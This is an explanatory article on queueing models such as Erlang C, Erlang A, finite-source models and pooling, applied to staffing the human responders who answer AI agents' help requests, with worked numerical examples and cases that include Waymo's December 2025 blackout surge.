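# Queueing, ranking and routing AI agents' help requests among human responders

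## Help requests and the people who answer them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, while a person steps in only now and then. When an agent reaches a question or a decision that it cannot or should not settle alone, it can pass the matter to a human. That is a help request, and it takes up some of the human's time. The people who answer help requests are responders, and those who share one stream of requests form a responder pool. (Call-center researchers call the staff on the telephones "agents"; the word "responder" avoids the clash.)

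When many agents ask for help at once, some requests have to wait, because a person can think about roughly one question at a time. Somebody then has to choose which request goes first and who takes it, a choice that hardly arises when one agent has one attentive person. Queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines, grew out of the same problem in early telephone exchanges. Call centers and emergency departments have dealt with similar problems for decades.

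### From question to answer

Agents stop to ask for different reasons. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, its coding agent, by why the agent had stopped. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Gathering diagnostic information or test results made up 21%, clarifying a vague or incomplete instruction 13%, asking for missing passwords or access 12%, and getting approval before an action 11%. These shares come from one product, used overwhelmingly for software, so an agent that books travel or handles invoices may well ask for other things.

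*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a small example of a queue. Two agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have paused and need the same person at the same moment. The first is working on a daily sales report and asks which time zone's midnight ends the business day. The second is writing a checkout page and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

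Suppose both questions come in at 10:00 and the person looks up from other work at 10:02. Those two minutes are waiting time. The person opens the sales-report thread, reads enough to recall what the report is for, decides that a business day ends at midnight in New York, and sends the answer at 10:07. Those five minutes are handling time. The sales-report agent resumes after seven minutes. The checkout agent has also waited seven minutes, and nobody has read its question yet. If it had found the company's discount policy in the meantime, it could have withdrawn the question before the person spent any time on it.

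Responders spend very little of their handling time typing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm run three web-browsing tasks at once. The participants wanted to leave the agents running and come back later, but coming back was laborious because the records of the agents' actions were long and repetitive. One said that after missing the moment "it's hard for me to go back". If that holds more widely, a late answer keeps the agent waiting and also means the responder needs longer to catch up. Twelve people are too few to estimate the size of the effect. In a later test, also with twelve participants, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve the accuracy of their judgments. Better displays may therefore shorten handling time without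 improving the answers.

### How many agents one person looks after

In mid-2026, most people outside the AI companies still didn't run several agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted the most agents each Codex user had working at the same time during the week before June 11. About 67% of users on business accounts and 64% on personal accounts never had two running together, and most of the others peaked at two. Among OpenAI's own workers, only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point. Conditions at OpenAI are unusually favorable because staff have no usage limits and plenty of in-house training, but Johnston and colleagues treat them as an early indication of what may happen elsewhere. The count covers only agents that are working, so it probably leaves out those that have paused on a question,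 and a person may owe answers to more agents than the figures suggest.

The fullest account of this work comes from inside Anthropic. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and they call human attention the bottleneck for agent output. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a human's input. The article's headline, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, is one employee's description of the job.

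Both numbers need care. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean-language summary of the study, reports that the agent hours cover only sessions that employees launched themselves, leave out waits of more than 30 minutes, and include subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task. Many subagents presumably report to another agent and never ask a person for help, so the ratio of 6 to 1 does not mean that each person has six agents waiting for help. Waiting for input is also broader than waiting for an answer, since it includes agents that have finished their work and are idle until their next instruction. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. That objection seems fair, because an idle agent does little harm if nobody needs its result yet.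 The 80% is good evidence that attention is scarce, but it only weakly indicates how much harm the waiting does.

Employees have responded by managing the flow of requests. Hochstein mentions, among other tools, an agent that triages requests from other agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on this kind of "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Meta-work also includes writing plans for other agents and building dashboards to monitor them, so 22% is an upper bound on the share spent on triage. The figure is also rough, because an automatic classifier estimated it from 2,000 one-line chat summaries.

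It is unclear whether the demand on people will grow. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and people keep handing over harder tasks and starting more sessions.

### Measuring the load

Imagine an organization with 600 agents, each of which sends a help request once every two hours on average. Requests then come in at 600 ÷ 2 = 300 an hour. This is the arrival rate, usually written λ. Suppose a responder needs five minutes, a twelfth of an hour, to deal with an average request from opening it to sending the answer. This is the mean handling time, S. Multiplying the two gives the offered load:

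a = λ × S = 300 × 1/12 = 25

If 600 agents each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes five minutes to handle, every hour brings 25 hours of work, enough to keep 25 responders busy without a break. If the agents asked once an hour instead, the work would need 50 responders. If a clearer display cut the original handling time to four minutes, it would need 20 rather than 25. The numbers are round for convenience, and they assume fairly independent agents, since in early 2026 only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand ran longer than 45 minutes.

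Utilization, the share of time responders are busy, is the offered load divided by the number of responders. With 30 responders it is 25/30, or 83%. With 26 it is 96%. With 20 the division gives 125%, which means there is more work than they can do. Twenty responders can answer 240 requests an hour while 300 arrive, so the backlog grows by 60 an hour and reaches 480 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Even with 30 responders some requests wait, because they do not arrive evenly spaced. A formula by the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang estimates how many wait and for how long.

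One more relation, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, ties the length of a queue to the time spent in it. Little's law states that

L = λ × W

where L is the average number of requests in the queue and W the average time each of them spends there. If requests in the example wait two minutes on average (a thirtieth of an hour), then 300 × 1/30 = 10 of them are waiting at a typical moment. Including the five minutes of handling makes W seven minutes and L equal to 35, of which 10 are waiting and 25 are in responders' hands. The 25 is the offered load again. The law is handy in reverse as well: a manager who sees 50 requests waiting on an average glance at the screen can work out that the average wait is 50/300 of an hour, or ten minutes.

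Little's law holds for averages taken over a long enough period in a system whose backlog does not keep growing. It holds regardless of the pattern of arrivals or the order in which responders take requests, so it cannot be used to tell a good order from a bad one. An average wait of two minutes may mean that everyone waits about two minutes, or that nine requests in ten are answered immediately and the tenth waits twenty minutes. L and W are the same whatever that tenth request was about.

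### Urgency and stakes

The subject of the tenth request affects both its urgency and its stakes, which are easy to confuse. Urgency is how fast the harm grows while the request waits, and stakes are how much is lost if it gets a wrong answer or none.

Help requests vary in both urgency and stakes. An agent holding an airline seat at a fare \$20 below the next one may ask whether to book it before the hold expires in ten minutes. This is urgent, but nobody can lose more than \$20. Another agent, tidying a company's storage, may ask whether it can delete an archive three weeks from now, when that archive is the only copy of seven years of customer records. That question can safely wait half an hour, but a careless "yes" would destroy the records. A great many requests are low in both urgency and stakes, while some are high in both, such as when an agent notices that a payment system is charging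 every customer twice and asks whether to switch it off.

Urgency mainly affects the order in which requests should be answered, while stakes matter more for deciding who should answer and how much time that person should spend. A queue that ranks by stakes alone would put the archive ahead of the airline seat and lose \$20 for no gain. Ranking by urgency alone works until the three weeks are nearly up. Urgency can change as a deadline approaches, so a ranking made on arrival becomes outdated.

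Agents are poor at conveying any of this. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared the requests to someone who needs a juice box opened and someone who has sliced a finger and is bleeding, both speaking up with "the same level of concern". Hochstein attributes this to agents lacking a good model of what the engineer is doing and trying to achieve. An agent that knows only its own task also cannot tell how its question compares with the ones already waiting.

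### Blocked agents and agents with other work

Urgency also depends on what the agent can do while it waits. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that lacks information may still be able to organize records or write code that the open question does not affect. The sales-report agent could lay out its charts before anyone settles the time zone. If it has twenty minutes of such work, an answer within that time causes no delay. A missing password is more likely to stop an agent at once.

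An agent can also guess and carry on. The sales-report agent might assume New York time and correct the report later if that was wrong, which requires only a little rework. A guess is riskier for the checkout agent, because if the page goes live with the wrong discount rule, the company loses money until someone notices.

A blocked agent cannot ask anything new, so blocking limits the queue's growth and can hide a shortage of responders. In the earlier example of 600 agents with only 20 responders, suppose that every request halts its agent, which then works for two hours between getting an answer and asking again. The responders still answer 240 requests an hour. By Little's law, applied this time to the whole fleet, an agent's full cycle lasts 600/240 = 2.5 hours, made up of two hours of work, five minutes with a responder and 25 minutes of waiting. The queue settles at about 100 requests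 and looks stable, even though a fifth of the fleet is idle, with 100 agents waiting and another 20 whose questions are being answered. If the agents could work around their questions and kept asking at the old rate, the backlog would instead grow by 60 requests an hour, and someone would soon raise the alarm.

### What the people in charge have to decide

Any system for answering agents' help requests involves four decisions, even if nobody has written them down. One is whether a request should join the queue at all. If earlier sales reports all use New York time, the agent can look that up instead of asking. If agents settled one question in five this way, the load in the running example would drop from 25 to 20. Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can adjust when staff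 are short. A higher threshold sends fewer requests to responders but leaves agents to decide more on their own, including some cases they will get wrong.

When the offered load is 25, meaning there is enough work to keep 25 responders busy on average, increasing the staff from 26 to 30 raises the spare capacity for absorbing a burst of requests from one person to five. Each time a responder becomes free, a rule or a triage agent may choose the next request, or the responder may take whichever one is in the top window on the screen.

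The remaining decision is who answers each request. It arises in a pool of 30 responders, but not for the two Codex agents, which have only one person to ask. A pricing manager might settle the coupon question in a minute, while a data engineer would need ten and could still get it wrong. The choice of responder therefore changes the handling time, and so the offered load, as well as the chance of a right answer.

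## How many responders a given load needs

An offered load of 25 needs at least 26 responders, because with 25 or fewer the backlog never settles. Whether 26 are enough depends on how long the requests can wait. The Erlang C model is still the tool call centers use most to work this out, according to *A practice-oriented overview of call center workforce planning* (Koole and Li, 2021).

### The Erlang C model

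Erlang C describes N identical responders who share one queue and take requests in order of arrival. *Telephone Call Centers*, by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, sets out the model's other assumptions. Requests arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). Handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short values and a few long ones, and don't depend on anything else in the system. No request leaves the queue before a responder takes it. The system has run long enough for its averages to settle.

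Under these assumptions, the chance that a new request finds everyone busy and has to wait is

C = T / (1 + a + a²/2! + a³/3! + … + a^(N−1)/(N−1)! + T), where T = (a^N / N!) × N/(N − a)

Here a is the offered load, and N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. Each term in the bottom line is proportional to the share of time the pool spends in one condition: 1 for nobody busy, a for one responder busy, and so on up to T for everyone busy. The mean wait, counting requests that get an immediate answer as zero, is

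W = C × S/(N − a)

where S is the mean handling time. The fraction S/(N − a) is the mean wait of those requests that do have to wait.

Some of these terms have more than 30 digits, so it is easier to build up the answer one responder at a time. Start with a simpler pool that turns away every request that finds all its responders busy. With no responders the share it turns away, B, is 1. With n responders it is

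B(n) = a × B(n−1) / (n + a × B(n−1))

For a load of 25 this gives B(1) = 25/26 = 0.962, then B(2) = 0.923, and eventually B(30) = 0.0526. One more step converts the result to a pool where requests wait instead. Writing ρ for utilization,

1/C = ρ + (1 − ρ)/B(N)

With 30 responders, ρ is 0.833 and 1/C is 4.00, so a quarter of requests wait. The same calculation gives the rest of the table for the running example of 300 requests an hour at five minutes each.

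| Responders | Utilization | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 3.9 minutes | 20 |
| 27 | 93% | 60% | 1.5 minutes | 7.5 |
| 28 | 89% | 46% | 46 seconds | 3.8 |
| 29 | 86% | 34% | 26 seconds | 2.1 |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 15 seconds | 1.2 |
| 35 | 71% | 4% | 1 second | 0.1 |

When someone can undo an agent's action only for a limited time, the share of requests that wait too long can matter more than the mean wait. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for enforcing rules on agents while they run, ties the queue for human decisions to this "reversibility window". The chance of waiting longer than a time t is C × e^(−(N − a)t/S), so 29% of requests wait more than five minutes with 26 responders, 8% with 27, and about one in 600 with 30. If a bank can recall an agent's transfers for only five minutes, 26 responders will be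 too late for 29% of them, even though the mean wait is 3.9 minutes.

### Why delay rises so steeply

Cutting the staff by 13%, from 30 responders to 26, multiplies the mean wait by almost 16. About three times as many requests have to wait, and the average wait among those requests is five minutes instead of one because the spare capacity, N − a, falls from five responders to one.

The smaller pool takes much longer to clear a backlog. When everyone is busy, 30 responders finish 360 requests an hour while 300 arrive, so they reduce a backlog by 60 an hour. Twenty-six responders finish 312 and reduce it by only 12. If a chance burst leaves 12 extra requests in the queue, the larger pool clears them in about 12 minutes, while the smaller one needs an hour, and another burst has probably come by then. A quiet spell before the burst doesn't help, because responders can't work on requests that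 haven't arrived yet.

Closer to full utilization, small changes in load or staffing have a large effect on waits. *QED Q's* (2006), a set of lecture slides from the Technion, gives an example with 100 staff who take three minutes and 45 seconds per call. At 1,585 calls an hour, the mean wait is about three and a half minutes. At 1,599 calls, less than 1% more, it is almost an hour, and hiring one more person brings it back to about three minutes. These are long-run averages, and a queue near full utilization takes a long time to reach them. A pool of 26 that starts the day with an empty queue would need hours to get close to its average of 3.9 minutes.

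Real queues roughly follow the same curve. Gans and colleagues reproduce a plot of 3,867 working hours at a small call center in 1999. Waits vary widely from hour to hour, but after neighboring points are averaged, waits rise with utilization much as the formula predicts.

On the steep part of the curve, slightly underestimating the load makes waits much longer. If 10% more requests arrive than planned, the mean wait with 30 responders rises from 15 seconds to 65. Koole and Li report that call centers regard a 5% forecasting error as the gold standard and regularly do much worse, even though most have years of records. An organization that has just deployed its agents has no such records to forecast from.

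Uneven handling times also lengthen the wait. A common approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of handling time divided by its mean. The exponential distribution has c = 1, which leaves the wait unchanged. Suppose instead that nine requests in ten are approvals that take two minutes, and the tenth is an investigation that takes 32. The mean is still five minutes, but c² is 3.24, and the wait with 26 responders roughly doubles, to about eight minutes. Agents' requests may well be this uneven, since one might need a password and another might need somebody to read a design. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows a related effect in a model of tasks that wait for a human team, where AI assistance can reduce the mean human time per task and still lengthen the mean wait.

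### The square-root rule

A rule of thumb gives nearly the same staffing without the recursion. Imagine an unlimited supply of responders, so that no request ever waits. The number of them busy at any moment then follows a Poisson distribution, with mean a and standard deviation √a. For a load of 25 the standard deviation is 5, so the number busy is usually somewhere between 20 and 30. A real pool should therefore cover the load plus some multiple of this standard deviation:

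N = a + β√a

The multiplier β sets the quality of service, and β = 1 gives 30 responders. Erlang described this relationship in 1924, and Gans and colleagues note that the Copenhagen Telephone Company had been using such rules since 1913.

The exact chance that a request has to wait is 25%. Estimating it as the chance that a normal distribution exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation gives only 16%, because that leaves out the queue. Requests that have to wait are still there when later ones come in, and delay those too.

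In 1981 Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt worked out what the chance of waiting tends to as the load grows while β stays fixed. In a large pool, B(N) is close to φ(β)/(Φ(β)√a), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left. The spare share of capacity, 1 − ρ, is close to β/√a. Put both into the formula for 1/C and the square roots cancel, while ρ approaches 1. This leaves the Halfin-Whitt approximation:

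C ≈ 1 / (1 + β × Φ(β)/φ(β))

For β = 1, Φ is 0.841 and φ is 0.242, so the approximation gives a C of about 22%, compared with the exact 25%. The estimated mean wait is 13 seconds instead of 15. With 26 responders, β is 0.2 and the approximation gives 77%, compared with the exact 78%. D'Auria recommends the limit as a first approximation for large loads in *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula* (2011), and it is accurate enough at a load of 25.

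A spreadsheet can run the recursion in 30 rows, so the approximation is mainly useful for showing how staffing scales. Four times the load needs only twice the margin of extra responders. If a load of 25 needs 30 responders, a load of 100 needs 110 rather than 120 to keep the chance of waiting about the same. This is also the basic argument for merging small pools.

How large β should be depends on what waiting costs. Suppose every hour that a request waits has a fixed price. Minimizing the total cost of staff and waiting with the exact formula gives 28 responders if that price is a third of a responder's hourly cost, 34 if it is ten times the hourly cost, and 41 if it is 500 times. A 1,500-fold increase in the price therefore adds only 13 responders. The weakness of this calculation is that it assigns the same price to every request. A pool of 28 may be right for an average request, but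 a request about a payment system that charges every customer twice could still wait as long as a question about time zones.

Call centers more often start from a target, and the standard one is to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Koole and Mandelbaum (2002), in *Queueing Models of Call Centers*, knew of no reasoned justification for those numbers. The running example would need 30 responders to meet the target, and an AI agent with twenty minutes of other work to do would gain nothing from such a quick answer.

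### Requests that lapse

In the Erlang C model, every request stays until somebody answers it, but agents' requests often leave sooner. A fare hold expires, a time-out lets the agent go ahead with a default, or the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws the question, which Wang and colleagues' model allows. The Erlang A model (A for abandonment) gives each request a patience, the time after which it leaves if nobody has taken it. In the simplest version, patience is exponentially distributed too.

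Waits in a busy queue fall sharply when even a few requests lapse. If patience averages ten minutes, a pool of 26 loses 5% of its requests and the mean wait drops from 3.9 minutes to 30 seconds. Gans and colleagues fitted the model to one half-hour at a call center with 223 people on the phones, where about 2% of callers hung up. If no one had hung up, the calls would have required more than 100% of the staff's time, so Erlang C could not be used. With two more people it could have been, but it would have predicted a wait of nearly seven minutes, while callers actually waited about half a minute. Gans and colleagues recommend Erlang A as the standard model. Koole and Li likewise find that using even a rough guess at patience, such as five or ten minutes, works much better than using Erlang C.

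Averaging the waits of only the requests that lapsed underestimates patience, because responders reached many of the more patient ones before they could lapse. *A Personal Tool for Workforce Management* (Garnett, Zeltyn and colleagues, 2002) instead divides the total time that all requests spent waiting by the number that lapsed. In its Israeli data, 360,000 callers got through after about two minutes and 90,000 gave up after about one. Dividing the total wait of 810,000 minutes by the 90,000 who gave up gives an average patience of about nine minutes.

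Lapses can also make an understaffed pool appear to have enough responders. With 20 responders for a load of 25 and an average patience of ten minutes, the queue averages about ten requests and the mean wait is two minutes. But 21% of requests, or 62 an hour, never get an answer. Some of those agents will have found what they needed, and others will have gone ahead on a bad guess. Both kinds of lapse shorten the queue equally in Erlang A, so whoever runs the pool has to record why each request lapsed.

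A developer may well set the same time-out for every request, whereas human patience varies. If each request lapses after exactly ten minutes, none leaves the queue unanswered before then, so an overloaded queue grows until waits approach that limit. Twenty responders would still lose about a fifth of the requests, but the answered ones would have waited nine minutes on average.

### Agents that stop asking

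Erlang C also assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many are already waiting. That isn't true of blocked agents, or of a factory where broken machines wait for a few repairers. The machine repair model, also called the finite source model, covers such cases.

Suppose there are M agents, each of which works for an average time Z between getting an answer and asking again. When k − 1 requests are open, the other M − k + 1 agents are working, so the next request comes at a rate of (M − k + 1)/Z. When k requests are open, the busy responders finish them at a rate of min(k, N)/S. In the long run the number of open requests must rise from k − 1 to k as often as it falls back, so the probability p(k) of having k open is

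p(k) = p(k−1) × (M − k + 1)/Z × S/min(k, N)

To compute it, set p(0) to 1, work up to k = M, and divide everything by the total.

Erlang C overestimates the delay for agents that stop and wait for help. With 600 such agents, each working for two hours between requests, and 26 responders, the mean wait is about one minute, compared with 3.9 minutes under Erlang C. Agents send no new requests while they are blocked. This lowers the arrival rate only from 300 an hour to 286, but near full utilization that is enough to shorten the wait this much.

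Blocking can also hide a shortage of responders, as it did earlier with 20 responders. N responders can keep at most N × (Z + S)/S agents going. If each agent works for ten minutes between questions and each question takes five minutes of attention, one person can keep at most three agents going. With ten agents, that person answers 12 questions an hour, so each agent's cycle lasts 50 minutes, of which it works for ten. On average two agents are working, one is getting help and seven are waiting. This means 80% of the agents are idle, even though a queue of seven questions hardly looks like an emergency. Removing seven agents would reduce output by only about a fifth. The share of agents at work is therefore a better warning sign than the length of the queue.

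Most fleets probably lie between the two models, because some agents can continue part of a task while they wait for an answer. Driverless taxis are closer to the finite-source case, because a car waiting for an assistant sends no further questions, though it may be stopped in the middle of an intersection. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

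### When one cause makes many agents ask

The most dangerous assumption is probably that requests arrive independently. If a password shared by 120 agents expires, all 120 ask for a new one at about the same time. A pool of 30 responders could handle those requests in 20 minutes if nothing else came in, but ordinary requests keep arriving at 300 an hour, which leaves capacity for only 60 more an hour. Five responders are free to start on the burst immediately, and the remaining 115 requests take almost two hours to clear, or about 70 minutes if blocked agents stop sending new requests. A request that arrives just after the burst waits about 19 minutes, compared with the usual mean of 15 seconds.

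These sums treat the queue like water that flows in and drains out at average rates, which is called a fluid model. Gans and colleagues show a fluid model that closely matches a simulated surge. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) uses a similar idea to work out staffing for a center that helps driverless cars. Each car in its model sends a large batch of tasks at once, so the queue behaves like a reservoir that fills in sudden jumps.

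The square-root rule needs only an adjustment for smaller bursts. If the same 300 requests an hour arrive in groups of b, the variance of the number of busy responders is (b + 1)/2 times as large. Groups of seven double the standard deviation from 5 to 10, so β = 1 gives 35 responders instead of 30. With groups of 49, it gives 50 responders who would be idle half the time, and few organizations would pay for that to cover an occasional bad hour.

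On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for an answer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars were left waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some of these were due to traffic and other ordinary causes.

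The pool's normal staffing had coped before. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the confirmation checks, which the company introduced as a precaution in its early days, had worked in smaller outages. The filing gives neither the number of requests nor the length of the waits, so the episode can't be used to test a staffing formula, but it does show how far the effects of a surge can spread. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of that time on hold, including much of one 53-minute call. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge of requests had also slowed the hotline.

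Stanford CIS, a center for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants might have to free particular cars first. A responder who handles each request separately could answer one correctly and still leave that car stuck behind another.

Waymo's remedies were mostly meant to prevent help requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the missing context, so fewer need to request help.

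## When one shared pool beats separate teams

The 30 responders in the running example share one queue, so the next request goes to whoever is free. Many organizations would split them by department instead, with a finance team answering the finance agents, for example. If there were five teams of six and each team got 60 requests an hour, an offered load of 5 per team, utilization would be 83%, the same as with one pool. But under Erlang C, the mean wait is 2.9 minutes with separate teams and 15 seconds with one pool.

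### Idle responders and waiting requests

With separate teams, a finance responder can be free while three requests wait for the legal team. If requests reach the teams independently, then about 90% of the time at least one team has somebody free while another has a queue. This can't happen in a shared pool, because a free responder takes the next request wherever it came from.

Only 25% of the pool's requests have to wait, compared with 59% in the separate teams. Requests that do wait are held for an average of one minute instead of five, because the pool has five responders' worth of spare capacity and each team has one responder's worth.

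Partial mergers help too, as Erlang C shows for the same 30 people and the same total load:

| Arrangement | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| Five teams of six | 59% | 2.9 minutes |
| Three teams of ten | 49% | 88 seconds |
| Two teams of fifteen | 40% | 48 seconds |
| One pool of thirty | 25% | 15 seconds |

Merging five teams into two achieves about four-fifths of the possible reduction. Responders don't have to move to share a pool. Gans and colleagues describe call centers in different places that merge "virtually" by sending calls over a network to whichever site can take them.

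### Why large pools can run busier

An organization can also use a merger to save staff. Under the square-root rule, a load of a needs a margin of β√a responders on top. If k equal teams share that load, each needs a margin of β√(a/k), and together they need

k × β√(a/k) = √k × β√a

Five teams therefore need √5, or about 2.2, times as much spare capacity as one pool to give requests the same chance of an immediate answer. Matching the pool's mean wait takes even more, because each team's queue moves more slowly. Each team would need eight responders to get its mean wait down to 17 seconds, or 40 people in total instead of 30.

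By the same arithmetic, bigger pools can keep responders busier without making requests wait longer. At a mean wait of roughly 15 seconds, eight responders with a load of 5 are busy 63% of the time, and 30 with a load of 25 are busy 83% of the time. Garnett and colleagues calculate that if four of the 30-person centers merge, the load becomes 100, and 107 responders can keep the wait at 15 seconds while being busy 93% of the time.

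But a manager who uses the whole gain to cut staff makes the pool fragile. If 5% more requests arrive than expected, the wait in the pool of 30 doubles to half a minute. In the pool of 107, it rises to about two minutes because the extra load occupies five of the seven spare responders.

### Requests and responders that differ

All of this assumes that merging teams does not change handling times and that the requests are similar enough to share a queue. In the earlier mix, nine in ten requests are two-minute approvals and the rest are 32-minute investigations. The approvals create a load of 9 and the investigations a load of 16. In one pool of 30 responders, correcting for uneven handling times raises the estimated mean wait to about half a minute for both types of request.

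If 11 responders handle the approvals and the other 19 handle the investigations, the same approximation gives average waits of about 13 seconds for approvals and two minutes for investigations, or 24 seconds overall. The approximation is too rough to establish that the split is faster, but merging clearly gains little or nothing here. Whether a two-minute wait is acceptable depends on how urgent the investigation is.

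Responders may also be slower outside their own field, so merging the five teams could increase the average handling time as legal questions reach finance people. Counting both waiting and handling, the pool still answers faster than separate teams until handling takes about 13% longer, or 40 seconds per request. If handling takes a minute longer, the load reaches 30 and the backlog never settles. Partial cross-training, in which people learn a second field, is one way to avoid choosing between a pool and separate teams.

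Familiarity with an agent's task matters for the same reason. If whoever is free takes the next request, an agent's second question has a one-in-six chance of reaching the person who answered its first in a team of six, and a one-in-thirty chance in the pool. Even people returning to a task they started have to catch up first, and a stranger presumably needs longer. Forty seconds is not much time to read a task's history. But many requests need no history; anyone with the right access can supply a missing password, for example.

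Merging teams can also change which requests come in. Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) model customers who see the queue and join only if the service is worth the wait. These customers ignore the delay they cause for the people behind them. In the worst of the numerical examples, pooling cut the total benefit of the service, minus the cost of waiting, by more than 95%, and in the model the loss can grow with the size of the system. Agents that look at the queue before deciding whether to ask or guess could cause the same problem, although their developers can change the rule they use to decide.

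### People who share a queue may slow down

The most problematic assumption behind pooling is that people work at the same speed whether they share a queue or have their own. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, studied a hospital in northern California that reorganized its emergency department in August 2008. Before the change, the more seriously ill patients waited in a common line, and when a bed came free, the triage nurse gave it to the most acute patient and assigned the next physician in a fixed rotation. Afterward, the nurse assigned the physician at triage, still in rotation, so each physician had their own line of waiting patients, along with six beds and two hallway gurneys to manage. A separate area for minor complaints kept the old system, which gave the researchers a control group. They compared how the two areas changed, using the records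 of 231,081 patients from 2007 to 2010.

*The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (final version, 2015) reports that under the personal lines, patients' stays became 17% shorter relative to the control group, or 39 minutes for a patient of medium severity. Waits became 9% shorter, or four minutes. The 2013 draft estimated a 10% reduction in length of stay, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. The draft found no sign that physicians were ordering fewer tests or X-rays, or admitting more patients to the hospital to get rid of them.

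Erlang C would predict the opposite, but the hospital's old system was a poor example of a pool. It assigned patients to physicians in rotation, even when a colleague had less to do, so it lacked much of the balancing that makes a pool fast. Patients were also waiting for beds, and no physician was in charge of emptying them. One told the researchers, "I wasn't in control so I didn't do much" to speed things up. The reform introduced personal lines and control over beds together, and the study can't separate their effects. A responder who answers agents' questions one at a time often has nothing comparable to a bed to manage, so I would not apply the 17% to that work.

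The researchers also disagree about the cause. The 2013 draft attributed the effect to social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the work. Its evidence was that discharges sped up slightly more in the last hours before physicians stopped receiving new patients than they did later in the shift. Wang and Zhou (2018), in *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, object that the rotation gave physicians the same patients however fast they worked, so slowing down would not have spared them any. The final version of the hospital study attributes the effect to ownership of patients and beds instead, which fits the rotation better.

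Wang and Zhou's own study, in a Shanghai supermarket, is a cleaner test of loafing, since cashiers have no beds to manage and little choice about how to do the job. Checkouts with their own line alternated with pairs that shared one, and the store assigned cashiers at random. Video and sales records covered 4,305 transactions over two days in 2014. With equally long queues, service took 10.7% longer at the shared lines, even though cashiers earned a bonus for each transaction. Cashiers sped up when more people were waiting, and the shared lines tended to be longer, which reduced the overall slowdown to 6.86%.

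In the running example, the merger would still shorten waits despite a 10.7% slowdown. The pool's mean wait would rise from 15 seconds to about 80, still less than half the 2.9 minutes with separate teams. The same slowdown would cancel the benefit of a smaller merger, or of one that also left people less familiar with the work.

The laboratory evidence that a shared line slows people down is weaker. In an online experiment in *Humans Are Not Machines* (Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha, 2018), participants rang up groceries by moving sliders, each acting as one of four cashiers, with the other three simulated. Among 113 people on flat pay, the median time per cart was 15.6 seconds with separate lines and 18.0 with a shared one. *Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"* (Long and Tong, 2023) describes two repeats with about 250 people each, neither of which found a statistically significant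 difference. The times were 21.7 seconds with separate lines and 21.9 with a shared one in one repeat, and 24.6 and 24.2 in the other.

In *Reflection on the Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"*, Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha (2022) reply that the new participants were much slower, which made the queues longer, and that the effect may disappear under heavy load. Judging by the arrival rate and the simulated cashiers' speed, the checkouts ran at roughly 87% of capacity in the original and 94% in the repeats. If the reply is right, pooling would be safest when a pool is busiest. But the supermarket slowdown was about the same whether queues were long or short, which is some evidence against the reply.

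A later pair of online experiments, set in health care, again found that people worked faster with separate lines, with no loss of quality. Song, Armony and Roels (2024), in *Queue Configurations and Operational Performance*, attribute part of the gain to people knowing better how much work was waiting for them. Feeling responsible for those in line slowed people down, perhaps by distracting them from the case in front of them. That is hard to reconcile with the hospital study's explanation, unless ownership helps mainly when people can influence the flow of work. The workload finding also suggests that showing each responder the length of the queue and their own share of it would be an easy remedy for slower work in a shared pool.

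### Dividing a pool in part

A single pool is a sensible default for short, similar requests that need little background. Dividing it makes the most sense when some requests take many times longer than others, or when responders who already know an agent's task can skip a lot of reading. If the groups stay large, a small saving in handling time is enough to offset the split. Two groups of fifteen answer as quickly as one pool of thirty if the division shortens handling by about 5%, or 15 seconds per request. Five teams of six would need a saving of about 14%.

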